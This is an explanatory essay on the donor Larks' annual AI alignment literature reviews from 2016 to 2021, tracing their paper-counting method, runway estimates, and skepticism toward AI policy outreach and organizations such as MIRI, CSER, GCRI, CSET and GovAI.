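# Larks' annual AI alignment reviews and their skepticism of AI policy research, 2018–2021

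## How the reviews worked and why they counted papers

Larks is the pseudonym of a donor who published a long review of AI safety research every year from 2016 to 2021 and used it to choose which charities to fund. The later editions are titled "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison". AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The charities reviewed work on it because they see failure as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. Larks posted the reviews on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same readers. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find where their money or working time does the most good, so many of those readers had money to donate.

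Larks shared little about themselves, but their background in finance shows in the reviews. In the 2018 edition, they blamed any omissions on procrastination, a strategy game and a new job at a hedge fund. A year later, they attributed their habit of trusting past results over impressions of people to a career in institutional investment. Larks compared the reviews to the work of a securities analyst and of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates global health charities for donors. They admitted in 2016 that the comparison with GiveWell was flawed. GiveWell can estimate the years of life that a donation adds, and an analyst can look at profits, but nobody can measure how much a paper on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction. Much of Larks' method is a way to judge research without that measurement.

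*Timeline of AI safety*, a web chronology of the field, lists the start of the series among the events of 2016. In that first edition, Larks compared about a dozen groups, then donated mostly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on the mathematical foundations of AI, and to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Larks repeated the comparison in less time for the 2017 edition and made the larger donations to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a very small research group.

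Both editions already had a passage on politics, arguing that pushing for regulation before AI experts agree does more harm than good. The two versions are nearly identical, except that the 2016 one first concedes that AI risk looks like a textbook case of one party's actions harming others, for which economists have standard remedies such as taxes and liability rules. Larks then called this line of thought a mistake, and the word "now" in that sentence suggests that Larks had once agreed with it.

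### From reading list to donation

Larks began each edition by compiling a reading list. When a reader of the 2018 edition asked how Larks kept up, Larks described an unsystematic mix of organizations' websites, some key authors' personal pages, the references in very recent papers, later papers that cited a few landmark ones, a weekly alignment newsletter, and whatever turned up on Facebook and Twitter. Larks also asked the organizations what else to read, because many of them failed to list their own work. Larks wrote before the year was over, so each edition covered the previous December in place of the current one.

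Most of the papers Larks read got a paragraph. It usually explains what the paper does and ends with a judgment, which may be high praise, a complaint or an admission of confusion. In 2016 Larks also asked whether researchers with no interest in safety would have produced a paper anyway, and valued it less if so. The 2018 and 2019 editions list a joint paper under the organization that led it and mention the other contributors separately.

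Next, Larks compared the organization's output for the year with its spending. This gives average cost-effectiveness, but a donor wants to know what the next dollar will buy, so Larks started from the average and looked for reasons why extra money might achieve more or less. Larks had no formula for this and weighed output against resources by judgment, conceding more than once that the attempt to turn charity selection into a science had failed.

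The one real calculation in the reviews concerns runway, how long an organization could operate on the money it already has. The 2019 edition uses a simple version:

$$\text{runway in years} = \frac{\text{cash and pledged funding}}{\text{planned budget for the next year}}$$

At the end of 2019 MIRI had about $9.35 million and planned to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, which Larks calculated as a runway of 1.4 years. The figure was 2.2 years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and 0.7 for Ought, a San Francisco group studying how to break hard questions into easy ones. Larks treated a short runway as a sign of urgency. Larks counted a long one against a charity, partly because the money was sitting idle and partly because a charity with large reserves no longer has to convince donors.

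In 2018 Larks thought a year's reserves were plenty for a charity. A reader objected that a charity which raises money once a year would then come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks accepted that eighteen months might be fairer, and the 2019 edition uses roughly that figure. By that standard, MIRI's sixteen and a half months of reserves was unremarkable. The Global Priorities Institute told Larks that runway meant little in its case, because Oxford University required it to fund each hire's whole contract in advance.

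Before publishing, Larks sent most of the organizations a draft of their own section. This presumably caught errors, and it gave Larks budget figures that outsiders could not otherwise see. But the arrangement depended on goodwill. FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the 2017 comparison, and Larks agreed with regret. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative asked Larks to remove its section after the 2018 edition was published, and Larks reluctantly complied. Larks disclosed having once been a summer fellow at MIRI and having friends at most of the groups under review.

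Larks put the donation decision last and wrote it in rot13, an easily decoded cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. This was meant to let readers form their own view of the evidence before they saw the decision.

### Papers in, outreach out

Organizations earned credit in these reviews mainly by publishing papers. Larks gave two reasons, in almost the same words in 2017, 2018 and 2019. The first was that papers are much easier to measure than outreach, because interest in AI safety had grown a lot but it was hard to tell who deserved credit for that. The second was that progress on safety has to come from persuading AI researchers, and good technical work persuades them in a way that popular or political campaigning does not.

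I would not want to run these two reasons together, a careful donor might say, and the donor would be right.

The difficulty of measuring outreach is a reason to leave its value unestimated rather than count it as zero. The argument for giving outreach a low value is the claim about who needs persuading, and a donor who doubts that claim could accept everything Larks wrote about measurement and still fund a campaign. One reader of the 2017 edition proposed testing this by assuming that outreach to the general public does good on average and seeing how the conclusions change. Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 edition includes such a test.

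The same view of progress shaped how Larks valued different kinds of paper. The 2018 and 2019 editions describe success as a loop. Researchers identify interesting problems, which draws in new people, then solve some of those problems, which gives the field prestige and draws in more. Larks pointed out that strategy research, which is non-technical work on how AI may develop and how people should respond, has no place in this loop. AI policy research is the part of strategy research that deals with laws, standards, institutions and international agreements. In 2018 Larks found that fewer strategy pieces than before led to any change of view. In 2019 Larks also suspected that people already working in the field would write some of them without a donor's help.

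### What an outsider can check

Two cases from the 2016 edition show how little evidence donors have when they judge an organization by its influence rather than its papers. MIRI had answered a White House request for information on AI safety. Larks thought the submission was pretty good but could not tell whether it had any effect. Larks noted that the final White House report did not refer to it, but did not count that as much evidence of failure. The report did refer to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a group founded to do outreach, had persuaded leading AI researchers to sign. Larks thought the institute had plausibly helped to make AI safety respectable but could not say how much, even though a citation in an official document is about the best public evidence that this kind of work produces.

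The underlying problem is how well an outside donor can check what an organization achieved. Larks put this most directly in the 2018 entry on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Strategic work, Larks wrote, goes together with outreach such as lobbying the British government, and outreach is hard to evaluate and hard to credit to anyone in particular. Either difficulty can arise without the other. A donor may know who won a policy change without knowing whether it reduces any risk, or may see that the change is good while many groups claim to have caused it.

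The 2018 review includes a case that seems to support the policy side. Larks mentioned a paper by Natalie Jones and colleagues that called for a committee in the British Parliament to represent future generations, and noted that such a body had since been created. In the comments, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, explained that CSER had helped Jones and a team of students set up an All-Party Parliamentary Group on Future Generations and now served as its secretariat. The work led fairly directly to a concrete result, but readers learned of CSER's part in it from CSER's own director. Such groups are also informal gatherings of members with no power to make law, so it was still unclear whether this one reduced any risk.

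A reader can judge a policy paper's quality from its text, but not its influence. Larks judged that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report for policymakers by Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors, introduces a wide range of threats well but barely touches existential risk. Anyone can read the report and agree or disagree. Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the co-authors, wrote in the same comments that it had "significantly influenced the conversation". He may well have been right, but readers can't check that from the report. Larks's rule of counting papers therefore covered the part of policy research that a reader can inspect and left out its influence, which was presumably most of what funders were paying for.

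Technical research (work on the AI systems themselves, such as algorithms, proofs and experiments) could also be hard for Larks to evaluate. In 2019 Larks described "somewhat of a paradox": a non-expert finds "wordy" papers much easier to understand and evaluate than technical ones, yet Larks considered the technical ones much more valuable. Larks admitted to not having checked all the proofs, and wrote of one mathematical paper in 2017 that it seemed impressive but that its content had not really sunk in. If Larks had judged papers only by how easy they were to check, policy papers would have ranked higher than technical ones.

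Larks valued technical papers because of a belief that other people could check them. In 2016 Larks called technical work a credible signal of quality, both to donors and to mainstream machine learning researchers, and liked that each result can build on earlier ones. Relying on other people's checks is reasonable for a non-expert, though it requires trusting the experts. Larks did not always trust them, and complained in 2018 that conventional peer review was extremely bad at keeping out weak AI safety papers.

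### MIRI stops publishing

Larks also demanded public output from technical researchers, including those at MIRI, the charity Larks had supported longest. In 2017, MIRI described a series of posts on its research forum as a major achievement of the year. Larks declined to review them until somebody wrote them up as papers, because outsiders could hardly judge them as forum posts, but still gave to MIRI that year.

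Late in 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It had published essentially nothing that year apart from some explanatory pieces. Larks took the case for secrecy seriously. Some results might help people build dangerous systems, and a donor who insists on seeing everything gives researchers a reason to publish what they should keep quiet. But a group that has discovered nothing looks the same from outside as a group with important secrets. Larks also listed less flattering explanations, including that the researchers enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or that they were doing something bad and wanted to hide it.

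Larks considered how donors could trust research that was kept secret. They could rely on the researchers' character if the researchers' morals were impeccable and well understood, but Larks did not think MIRI met that standard and doubted that many other organizations did. Employees might expose wrongdoing without revealing the dangerous ideas. The most practical suggestion was that a few large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks noted that if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not made it public.

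Larks, who had donated to MIRI for many years, wrote in the enciphered conclusion that the lack of disclosure made it impossible to give again "in good faith". Larks also cited MIRI's large budget and reserves, and made the same decision in 2019. Larks did not conclude in either edition that MIRI's research had become worse, and still regarded it as work that hardly anybody else would do.

The papers rule is harder to read as a pretext for disliking policy groups because Larks's favorite charity, MIRI, also lost its donation under it. MIRI's results existed in writing, though, so a trusted expert with access could have read them and reported back. Access helps less with a policy group, because an insider might see the briefing papers and sit in on the meetings and still not know whether the minister would have made the same decision without the group's work.

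## The 2018 and 2019 editions: the case against pushing for regulation

Larks had a second reason for not funding policy influence, besides the trouble of checking it: some attempts at influence would probably do harm. The argument is in a short passage headed "Politics", which Larks carried over from earlier years and printed in almost the same words in 2018 and 2019. Its target is policy outreach, meaning attempts to persuade officials, politicians or the public, as distinct from publishing research. It goes roughly like this:

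1. Officials make policy on technical subjects, and outside experts and interest groups advise and lobby them.
2. No useful policy on AI will pass until the leading machine learning researchers agree.
3. Pushing for regulation before then makes agreement less likely, because researchers will take it for an attack by ignorant outsiders.
4. Researchers who resent safety law will be harder to persuade to take extra precautions voluntarily, and the law itself may turn out to be useless.
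5. Policy outreach to the general public is therefore "probably negative in expectation", meaning that on average it does more harm than good.

Larks presented the starting point as an impression and cited no studies, but supported it with comparisons to genetically modified (GM) foods, climate change and nuclear power.

Larks kept the same conclusion in 2019 but made small changes to the wording. Larks applied the claim about how policy gets made to "most subjects" rather than just technical ones, and replaced a list of employers (Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Baidu) with "academia and industry". The most interesting edit was to the discussion of nuclear power, which appears twice in 2018, first alongside GM foods as a target of ignorant opposition, then as the one field where scientists are fairly happy with punitive safety rules. Larks cut the first mention in 2019 and kept the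 second.

### Advising officials and campaigning in public

Most of the argument is about lobbying governments, but the conclusion is about the general public. The difference matters because the argument's first step supports some kinds of policy work. If officials write technical rules on the advice of experts, people who worry about AI have good reason to be among those experts.

Seth Baum, who runs GCRI, made a similar point in the comments on the 2019 edition. He thought the important distinction was between issues that matter to voters and campaign donors and issues that "fly more under the radar". AI was still in the second group, at least in the United States, which gave expert insiders more chance to have an effect. On Baum's account, a public campaign could even be harmful, since it might move AI into the first group. This is not a reason to avoid talking to officials, however.

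The second step, that no useful policy will pass without expert agreement, is hard to test because it depends on what counts as "useful." Governments can pass laws that experts oppose. Larks could reply that those laws won't be useful, but that needs an argument, and the passage doesn't include one.

A crisis could also force governments to act before researchers agree. In both editions Larks recommended a blog post that discusses this, *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (2018). It came out of a public debate between Richard Ngo, who was optimistic about careers in AI policy, and Ben Pace, who was pessimistic. Ngo wrote up both positions, and Pace edited the result. Ngo expected AI systems less capable than humans to cause political and economic shocks within a few decades, for example through mass unemployment or new weapons. He thought governments would panic, and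 advisers who had spent years working out what to do would suddenly have real influence. He took the idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that governments in a crisis use whatever ideas are lying around.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* was more worried about the same scenario. If a military AI test went badly wrong, public outrage might push the government into hasty regulation, and the commenter saw no reason to expect a better law than the existing ones on computer crime. Both versions weaken the claim that useful policy has to wait for consensus, but they support doing policy research early, not stirring up the outrage.

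### GM foods, climate change and nuclear power

GM foods are the best fit of the three comparisons. Larks feared that researchers would dismiss calls for AI regulation the way many scientists dismiss campaigns against GM crops. In the comments on *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, one reader suggested that environmental groups blocking these crops was an example of a small, committed group making the world worse. But in the 2019 edition, Larks reviewed a paper by Andy Grotto that draws lessons for AI from the history of GM regulation in the United States and Europe, and doubted that such different technologies made a good comparison. Larks's own comparison is narrower, since it concerns only how scientists react to campaigners, but some of the same doubt applies.

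The climate comparison fits less well. Larks wanted to avoid the "us-vs-them" situation that climate change had produced, but climate scientists are not the targets of the campaign for regulation. Most of them agree about the problem and want governments to act, and the opposition comes largely from industries and voters. Policy stalled despite this expert consensus. The comparison does support the narrower warning about the general public, because climate change became such a bitter subject after large numbers of voters took sides.

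Larks offered nuclear power as an exception, explaining that many of the people who first raised concerns were scientists themselves. Baum, whose father had worked as an engineer in the industry, said this was factually wrong and that many nuclear scientists and engineers resent the rules. He thought people overestimate the medical harm from radiation, so regulators hold nuclear power to a much higher standard than fossil fuels.

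Baum's better example was recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. He recommended a study of it by Katja Grace. In the 1970s biologists themselves called for limits on these experiments and helped write the rules. Baum concluded that scientists have to support regulation, which is close to what Larks believed. But the biologists accepted rules while they were still unsure how dangerous the work was. Early regulation doesn't have to alienate researchers if they take the lead in it.

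Baum also pointed out that a lot of AI policy doesn't restrict anybody. Governments can coordinate projects, harmonize standards, check the quality of applications or set directions for research. A researcher seems unlikely to resent a shared technical standard as much as a ban. Baum agreed that anyone doing policy outreach should consider how AI researchers will react, and had published work saying so. I think this leaves Larks with a decent argument against adversarial campaigns for restrictive rules, but a weak one against other kinds of AI policy.

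In 2017 Larks was not optimistic about an unnamed publicity project at CSER, because popular efforts might damage the field's credibility. The project turned out to be a modification of the computer game *Civilization V* that lets players research superintelligence. In 2018 Larks reported that the media attention "seemed less bad than I expected", which is weak evidence against the worry because it comes from only one game.

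Larks did not object to everything aimed at the public, either. The 2019 edition calls Kelsey Piper's introduction to AI risk for Vox the best non-technical one Larks had seen. It also discusses the Future of Life Institute's campaign for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Larks thought this might build the institutional capacity to ban other dangerous technologies later, but noted that not everyone agreed the ban was desirable. This is hard to reconcile with the "Politics" passage, which makes no exception for regulation that serves as practice for later bans.

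### Rules without a solution to mandate

The fourth step includes the claim that regulations "may actually be totally ineffective". Larks explained why most clearly in a 2019 review of a paper by Peter Cihon of FHI, who wanted international standards to cover safety, like those of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Larks saw such standards as a way to mandate best practices, but nobody had yet developed best practices for the long-term problem of controlling very capable AI, so Larks could not see how a standard would directly help.

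This objection is different from the one about expert consensus. Both can be called objections to premature regulation, meaning rules sought before AI experts agree on them or before a technical solution exists to mandate. The technical objection would hold even if every machine learning researcher supported regulation, because they would not know what to require.

Ngo accepted that people worried about AI did not know which interventions to ask for, but drew the opposite conclusion, that this made policy research more valuable. The two positions are compatible if research is treated separately from lobbying. A commenter on *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* made this distinction, estimating that 1% of all lobbying in the United States would take about 120 lobbyists and $35 million a year. The commenter thought it would obviously be a mistake to spend that much before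 knowing which policies would help.

Behind this is a disagreement about what is most likely to go wrong. Ngo thought that researchers would probably find a technical solution to AI safety, but that most solutions would need careful oversight, with perhaps a 50-50 chance of getting it. Pace thought a solution was unlikely, but that people would probably implement it well if they found one. A simple model shows why this matters so much for policy. Let $s$ be the probability of finding a solution and $o$ the probability of good oversight once it exists:

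$$P(\text{success}) = s \times o$$

If $s$ is 0.8 and $o$ is 0.5, which is roughly Ngo's view, raising $o$ by ten percentage points adds eight points to the chance of success, and raising $s$ by ten adds five. (Only the 0.5 is Ngo's number. The other values are made up for illustration.) Something like Pace's view would put $s$ at 0.2 and $o$ at 0.9. Ten more points of oversight then add two points, and ten more on the technical side add nine. The model leaves out how hard each improvement is to make, but it shows how two people could agree about everything governments do and still disagree about whether to fund policy work.

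Larks gave no such probabilities. The review of Cihon suggests a view closer to Pace's, as does the general preference for technical research.

Pace's case against policy differed from Larks's, however. Pace thought that small groups can sometimes have an enormous effect, that talented people should look for these opportunities, and that policy was a poor place to find them. He also said he had thought about policy careers for only 20 to 30 hours. In his view most failed projects do nothing, whereas Larks thought they could make things worse. Most of the post Larks sent readers to is Ngo's case in favor of policy. Ngo argued that governments are very big levers and drove successes such as the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet. Larks reviewed the post in 2018 without giving a verdict.

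### How policy papers fared

Larks was kinder to policy papers than the "Politics" passage might suggest. In 2018 Larks praised *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* by Allan Dafoe of FHI, which introduces the field to future researchers. Larks liked that it lowered the barrier to entry, and saw its coverage of threats from general AI as well as present-day systems as a major plus. But the praise was conditional, as Larks considered the agenda potentially very valuable "if you are highly concerned about the governance side of AI".

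*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* got a similar but less favorable review. Larks thought the paper did its job well, but marked it down for its lack of attention to existential risk and out of a general skepticism about "politicians' ability to help with AI safety". Larks suspected its main benefit was to build credibility for later. Similarly, Larks found parts of a paper by Baum on countering misinformation about superintelligence quite sophisticated, but doubted some of the remedies because AI safety did not seem "very amenable to popular or state pressure".

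In 2019 the objections were more specific. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set safety outcomes and leave private regulators to write the detailed rules. Larks could see why private regulators might be nimbler than public ones, and compared them to company auditors, but objected that the measures of success might become irrelevant once AI was much more capable. Larks also doubted that governments would give up regulatory powers they already had, so the scheme would probably have to come before ordinary regulation, which is a problem for anyone who thinks it is too early to regulate.

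Larks was harsher about the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which were optional at the time. To Larks they seemed to be mostly banal statements about things like non-discrimination. Larks could find no mention of existential risk, even though CSER was among the groups that had given input. Larks was not optimistic about political solutions in general, and wrote that the guidelines "did not change my mind". The guidelines are fair evidence that official documents could ignore what Larks cared about, but weaker evidence on whether the input was a waste, since nobody knows what the text would have looked like without it.

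The 2019 edition labels papers by topic, so readers can see which policy and strategy work Larks liked best. Larks used the phrase "excellent paper" for only two of those labeled "Strategy" and none of those labeled "Politics". Both are economic models. Leopold Aschenbrenner's relates economic growth to spending on safety. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modeled a race to build general AI and recommended government procurement and a tax on unsafe AI. A tax is the kind of textbook remedy Larks had rejected in 2016, so Larks could admire a paper that called for government intervention, though the formal model probably helped.

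Larks came to see less value in strategy research as a whole. In 2017 Larks praised a GCRI paper for its "insightful, convincing and actionable" criticism of talk about an AI arms race. When Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against such talk in 2018, Larks noted that much of their reasoning had already appeared in the GCRI paper. By 2019 Larks no longer mentioned having found earlier strategy pieces helpful, and wrote that many did not add much.

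This is a reasonable complaint from someone who reads as much as Larks does, but it is a poor way to judge a paper written for officials, to whom the argument may be new. Larks recognized this in the case of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose intended readers were policymakers and AI researchers.

### GCRI, CSER and CSET

Larks considered GCRI and CSER comparable, since both worked on several existential risks and mainly produced strategy research. In 2018 GCRI spent about $140,000, with Baum as its only full-time researcher, while CSER had a budget of around $1 million. In that edition's encoded conclusion, Larks wrote that it was not clear that GCRI had produced less in total than CSER, and that it had worked "on a dramatically smaller budget". Larks donated to GCRI again but not to CSER. The other 2018 donation to an organization went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

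Readers cannot fully check this decision. GCRI had told Larks some things in confidence, and Larks said these might have affected the conclusion.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied in the comments on the 2018 edition. He explained that most of CSER's first researchers had arrived in 2016 and their papers then had to get through journals, so 2018 was a better guide to its normal output than earlier years. He also listed fourteen papers that he said the review had left out, a serious omission for a method that depends on comparing papers with budgets. But the list also supports Larks's complaint that CSER's choice of topics was too eclectic. The papers' topics include waterbirds, farming, biosecurity and disaster law, and Ó hÉigeartaigh labeled only two of the fourteen as being about AI.

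He also mentioned CSER's policy work. It had helped set up the parliamentary group for future generations and, on request, had written briefs for the House of Lords on the future effects of AI, on forecasting its development, and on AI safety and existential risk. This looks very much like Larks's own description of how technical policy gets made, with officials consulting outside experts, and it is not the adversarial pressure that Larks warned about. Whether or not the briefs changed anything, the argument in the "Politics" passage gives no reason to think they did harm.

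CSER did no better in 2019. Larks noted its outreach to Parliament and its submission to an EU consultation, but was "not sure how to judge the value of these". The papers Larks reviewed included work on population ethics, climate treaties, animal feed and household debt after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. The decoded verdict was that CSER's research was "just not focused enough" to justify a donation for AI risk. This criticism concerns the subject of the research, and would apply equally to a laboratory that worked in too many technical fields.

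GCRI's spending rose to $250,000 in 2019, but Larks reviewed only three of its papers, compared with nine the year before. That is roughly $83,000 per paper, up from $16,000. This measure is crude, since a short article counts the same as a major study, but the direction is clear enough. GCRI attributed the drop in papers partly to timing and partly to a decision to favor quality over quantity. Larks donated anyway, in case it was just timing, and wanted to see more the next year. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to smaller projects, were also on the 2019 list.

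These donations show that Larks was willing to fund some policy groups despite this skepticism. The 2019 edition describes GCRI as doing policy outreach to governments, and Larks had criticized some of Baum's political writing as partisan. Larks still funded the research because there was a lot of it and it was cheap.

The 2019 edition hardly assessed its largest policy organization, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that advises the US government on the security implications of new technologies. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, founded CSET that year with $55 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of AI safety work. Larks noted that CSET was mainly focused on near-term AI issues and assumed that it didn't need more donations. This was sensible advice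 for a small donor, but it meant that Larks gave no verdict on an organization that had far more money than GCRI or CSER and was set up to do the kind of work Larks doubted most.

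## The 2020 and 2021 editions: what changed and what stayed

The "Politics" passage in the 2020 edition follows the same steps to the same conclusion as the 2019 version. Larks reprinted the 2020 passage word for word in 2021.

The only substantial addition came in 2020, in the sentence that treats nuclear power as an exception. Larks added that the safety rules had more or less stopped the technology from advancing, and that this had harmed the climate.

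This complaint differs from the rest of the passage, which warns that researchers will resent or evade the rules, because the nuclear rules, as Larks described them, worked too well. The example is also awkward for someone worried about extinction, since a rule that stopped dangerous research might be worth a lot of lost progress. Larks did not discuss this, though elsewhere in both editions he listed "not producing unsafe general AI in the meantime" among the problems to solve before anyone has safe general AI.

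Larks also kept the reasons for counting papers rather than outreach, and the complaint that many strategy pieces "do not add terribly much incremental value". The 2021 edition added a paragraph about how research leads to safety. Larks hoped that a growing share of AI researchers would care about safety and adopt safer techniques voluntarily, because workers, managers and specialist investors wanted them to. "This theory of change does not operate via politicians, governments or voters", Larks wrote, and admitted that it had weak spots, such as China. China is a large exception, because a voluntary norm among Western researchers would not restrain a country that ignores it, which is one of the usual reasons for wanting international agreements.

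In 2021 Larks slightly softened a passage about near-term issues such as algorithmic bias, unemployment and privacy. Some people see work on these issues as a way to introduce others to the larger risks. Larks had called this "a bad idea" in 2020, but cut those words in 2021 and conceded that such work might create governance institutions that could be useful later. Larks still found the approach somewhat disingenuous, and added that it might attract "grifters".

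The pandemic gave Larks more reasons to distrust governments. In both editions, Larks blamed privacy laws for making the disease harder to track. In 2020, Larks reviewed Victoria Krakovna's post on what the pandemic implied for AI, and thought it plausible that government intervention had made things worse overall.

### Too early, too late or beside the point

In these two years, Larks rarely criticized a policy paper for coming too early. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is a typical case. It came from the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of FHI, and proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The promise costs almost nothing now and would be worth a great deal if one company came to dominate the economy. Larks was glad to see new governance ideas but was not enthusiastic about this one,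 mainly because it would do little to reduce existential risk. Larks did not raise the warning about resentful researchers, which hardly applies to a voluntary scheme.

In 2020 Nick Bostrom and two co-authors told a parliamentary committee that Britain's planned research funding agency should focus on existential risks. Larks thought this worthwhile but a lot to ask, and feared that the opportunity had passed because Dominic Cummings, the government adviser behind the agency, had just left.

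*Future Proof* (2021), by Toby Ord and colleagues, recommended that the British government appoint a chief risk officer and keep AI away from the control of nuclear weapons. Larks liked it better, saying it did "a significantly better job" than many earlier policy pieces, and thought it was more realistic about how to bring about change. Neither recommendation depends on a consensus among machine learning researchers or a solution to alignment, so a reader could accept the whole "Politics" passage and still support both.

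The European Union was a harder test because it was planning actual regulation. In 2020 CSER researchers answered an EU consultation by recommending strict rules on AI. This is close to what Larks warns against in the "Politics" passage, but Larks did not repeat the warning here. Larks saw no explicit mention of catastrophic risks but thought some of the rules might do good in the long run. Larks also wondered whether the real aim was to slow AI down by making it hard to deploy in Europe, and noted that the researchers denied this.

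By the time of the 2021 edition, the EU had proposed its AI Act. Larks objected that the draft regulated "high risk" uses, such as biometrics and infrastructure, regardless of how powerful the system was. Larks thought much of DeepMind's work would escape the law for three separate reasons: the company was in Britain, much of its work had not reached the market, and the draft exempted general AI outside the high-risk uses. Larks considered the argument that the law's institutions could regulate general AI later, but replied that the EU often leaves flawed regulations unamended and that politicians may lose interest. This is the closest either edition comes to a specific objection to premature regulation, namely that an early law aimed at the wrong problem may not be corrected.

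The policy paper that Larks praised most was *AI & Antitrust* (2021), in which Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined whether cooperation between AI companies would break EU competition law. OpenAI had promised to help, rather than compete with, any other company that got close to general AI. Hua and Belfield argued that this safety commitment could be illegal, especially late in a race between market leaders. Larks called the paper an "excellent paper", which Larks had not said of any paper labeled "Politics" in 2019.

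Larks then suggested three options that Hua and Belfield had not considered: avoiding the EU, relying on slow enforcement, and pushing for weaker antitrust laws. A commenter on LessWrong called these "terrible options". One of the paper's authors replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that a later paper would argue against the third. Pushing for weaker antitrust laws is itself a campaign to change the law, but AI companies would welcome it, so it would hardly set researchers against safety.

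Larks also saw some value in preparing for a crisis. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and colleagues at GovAI listed the legal powers the US government could already use to shape AI. Larks approved of the focus on existing law, because in 2008 and March 2020 the government had relied heavily on repurposing programs it already had. Ngo had expected panicked governments to do much the same. Larks complained that the listed powers were mostly useful for competing with China and less useful for controlling general AI.

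### A policy that outsiders could follow

An outsider can sometimes check whether work on a small policy reaches its audience. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues quickly published a guide to writing one. Larks praised this as "good out-of-the-box thinking" and ran some web searches, which suggested that researchers looking for help would find the guide. In its annual report for 2020, GovAI counted more than 14,000 views of the guide, compared with about 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference.

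A year later Ashurst and a different group of co-authors analyzed the statements themselves. Larks concluded that they had generally not been very successful at making researchers pay attention to important things, and NeurIPS had discontinued them. The guide had reached its audience, with 14,000 views, but the requirement it served had achieved little.

Most claims of influence have not been checked by a second study. GovAI also reported that the Windfall Clause had inspired the Partnership on AI, an industry and nonprofit group, to start an initiative on shared prosperity. Even if this is right, it is not evidence of any effect on existential risk.

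Larks made the same point in 2021 about a paper by Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum on ways to influence AI companies. The paper listed past successes, but Larks was not convinced that many of these had done any good.

### GovAI and the other policy organizations

GovAI has its own entry in the 2021 edition because it left FHI that year. According to Larks, the move let its founder, Allan Dafoe, take a job at DeepMind and gave the group more independence from Oxford University. Larks regarded its earlier work as "quite good" and expected that to continue. The only drawback Larks saw was the loss of the university's prestige. GovAI had about $3.5 million, enough for two or three years, and was not actively seeking donations.

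Larks had already reviewed many of GovAI's papers in 2020 under FHI, when GovAI had nine core researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. GovAI's new entry therefore reflects a reorganization, not a change in Larks' view of policy research.

FHI became harder to assess. It shared no financial information with Larks in either year. In 2021 the university had temporarily banned it from fundraising, and Larks did not know why.

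Larks's opinion of CSER improved in 2020, but Larks still expressed doubts in 2021. In the encoded conclusion of the 2020 edition, Larks admitted to having been harsh on CSER in the past and wrote that its "productivity and focus has significantly improved". CSER had spent £854,000 that year and planned to spend about £1.2 million the next. In 2021 Larks cited a review by Nuño Sempere suggesting that many CSER researchers were not really working on the long-term future, and wrote that this was "also my impression". CSER told Larks in both years that its grants would end at various dates up to mid-2024, so a single figure for runway was not very informative.

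GCRI lost its place among Larks's donations. In 2019 Larks had given it the benefit of the doubt after a drop in output. The next year GCRI spent $300,000 and Larks reviewed four of its papers, or $75,000 per paper, which is hardly better than the year before. The papers' subjects included asteroid defense and the use of AI in interdisciplinary research. GCRI had about $600,000 and 1.5 years of runway, and it was one of the few groups openly asking for money. Larks did not mention it in the 2020 conclusion. The low output may be why, but Larks did not give a reason.

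GCRI spent $415,000 in 2021 and had a runway of 1.7 years. Larks reviewed six of its pieces, several of them about animals or the environment. Larks also reviewed its statement on the January 6 attack on the US Capitol and thought the link it drew to global genocide was "a bit of a stretch".

Larks reviewed fourteen CSET publications in 2021, up from two in 2020. Larks noted that CSET had good connections to the US government and that its founder, Jason Matheny, had left for senior posts in the new administration, but also found that it mainly hired people from politics and focused on near-term issues. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, gave CSET $47 million that year, more than two thirds of what Larks estimated the funder had spent on AI. Larks again assumed that CSET needed no more donations, and did not say whether Open Philanthropy was mistaken to give so much to the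 kind of work Larks trusted least.

Larks gave the warmest praise to a newcomer, the Center for Long-Term Resilience in London, which connects researchers on existential risk with the British government. Larks had the impression that its staff were "unusually skilful at this". The 2021 entry lists no research led by the center and no budget. The rule about counting papers was supposed to prevent Larks from praising an organization's influence on the basis of an impression.

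Another newcomer, Rethink Priorities, was expanding its work on AI governance and had about 16 months of runway. Larks liked its plans but pointed out that much of its research was private work for clients, which made it harder to evaluate.

Larks gave no real verdict on the Future of Life Institute in either year, and no figure for its runway. Larks did mention its lobbying for stricter EU rules and, in 2021, a gift worth at least $25 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge group that works mainly on near-term issues, has an entry in 2020 but not in 2021.

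Larks tried one outside measure in 2020, a citation count compiled by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel. FHI had by far the most citations from 2016 to 2020 for "meta" work on AI safety, which presumably includes strategy and policy, and GCRI came second. Citations are easy to check, but they measure influence among academics, not government ministers. Larks did not use the measure again in 2021.

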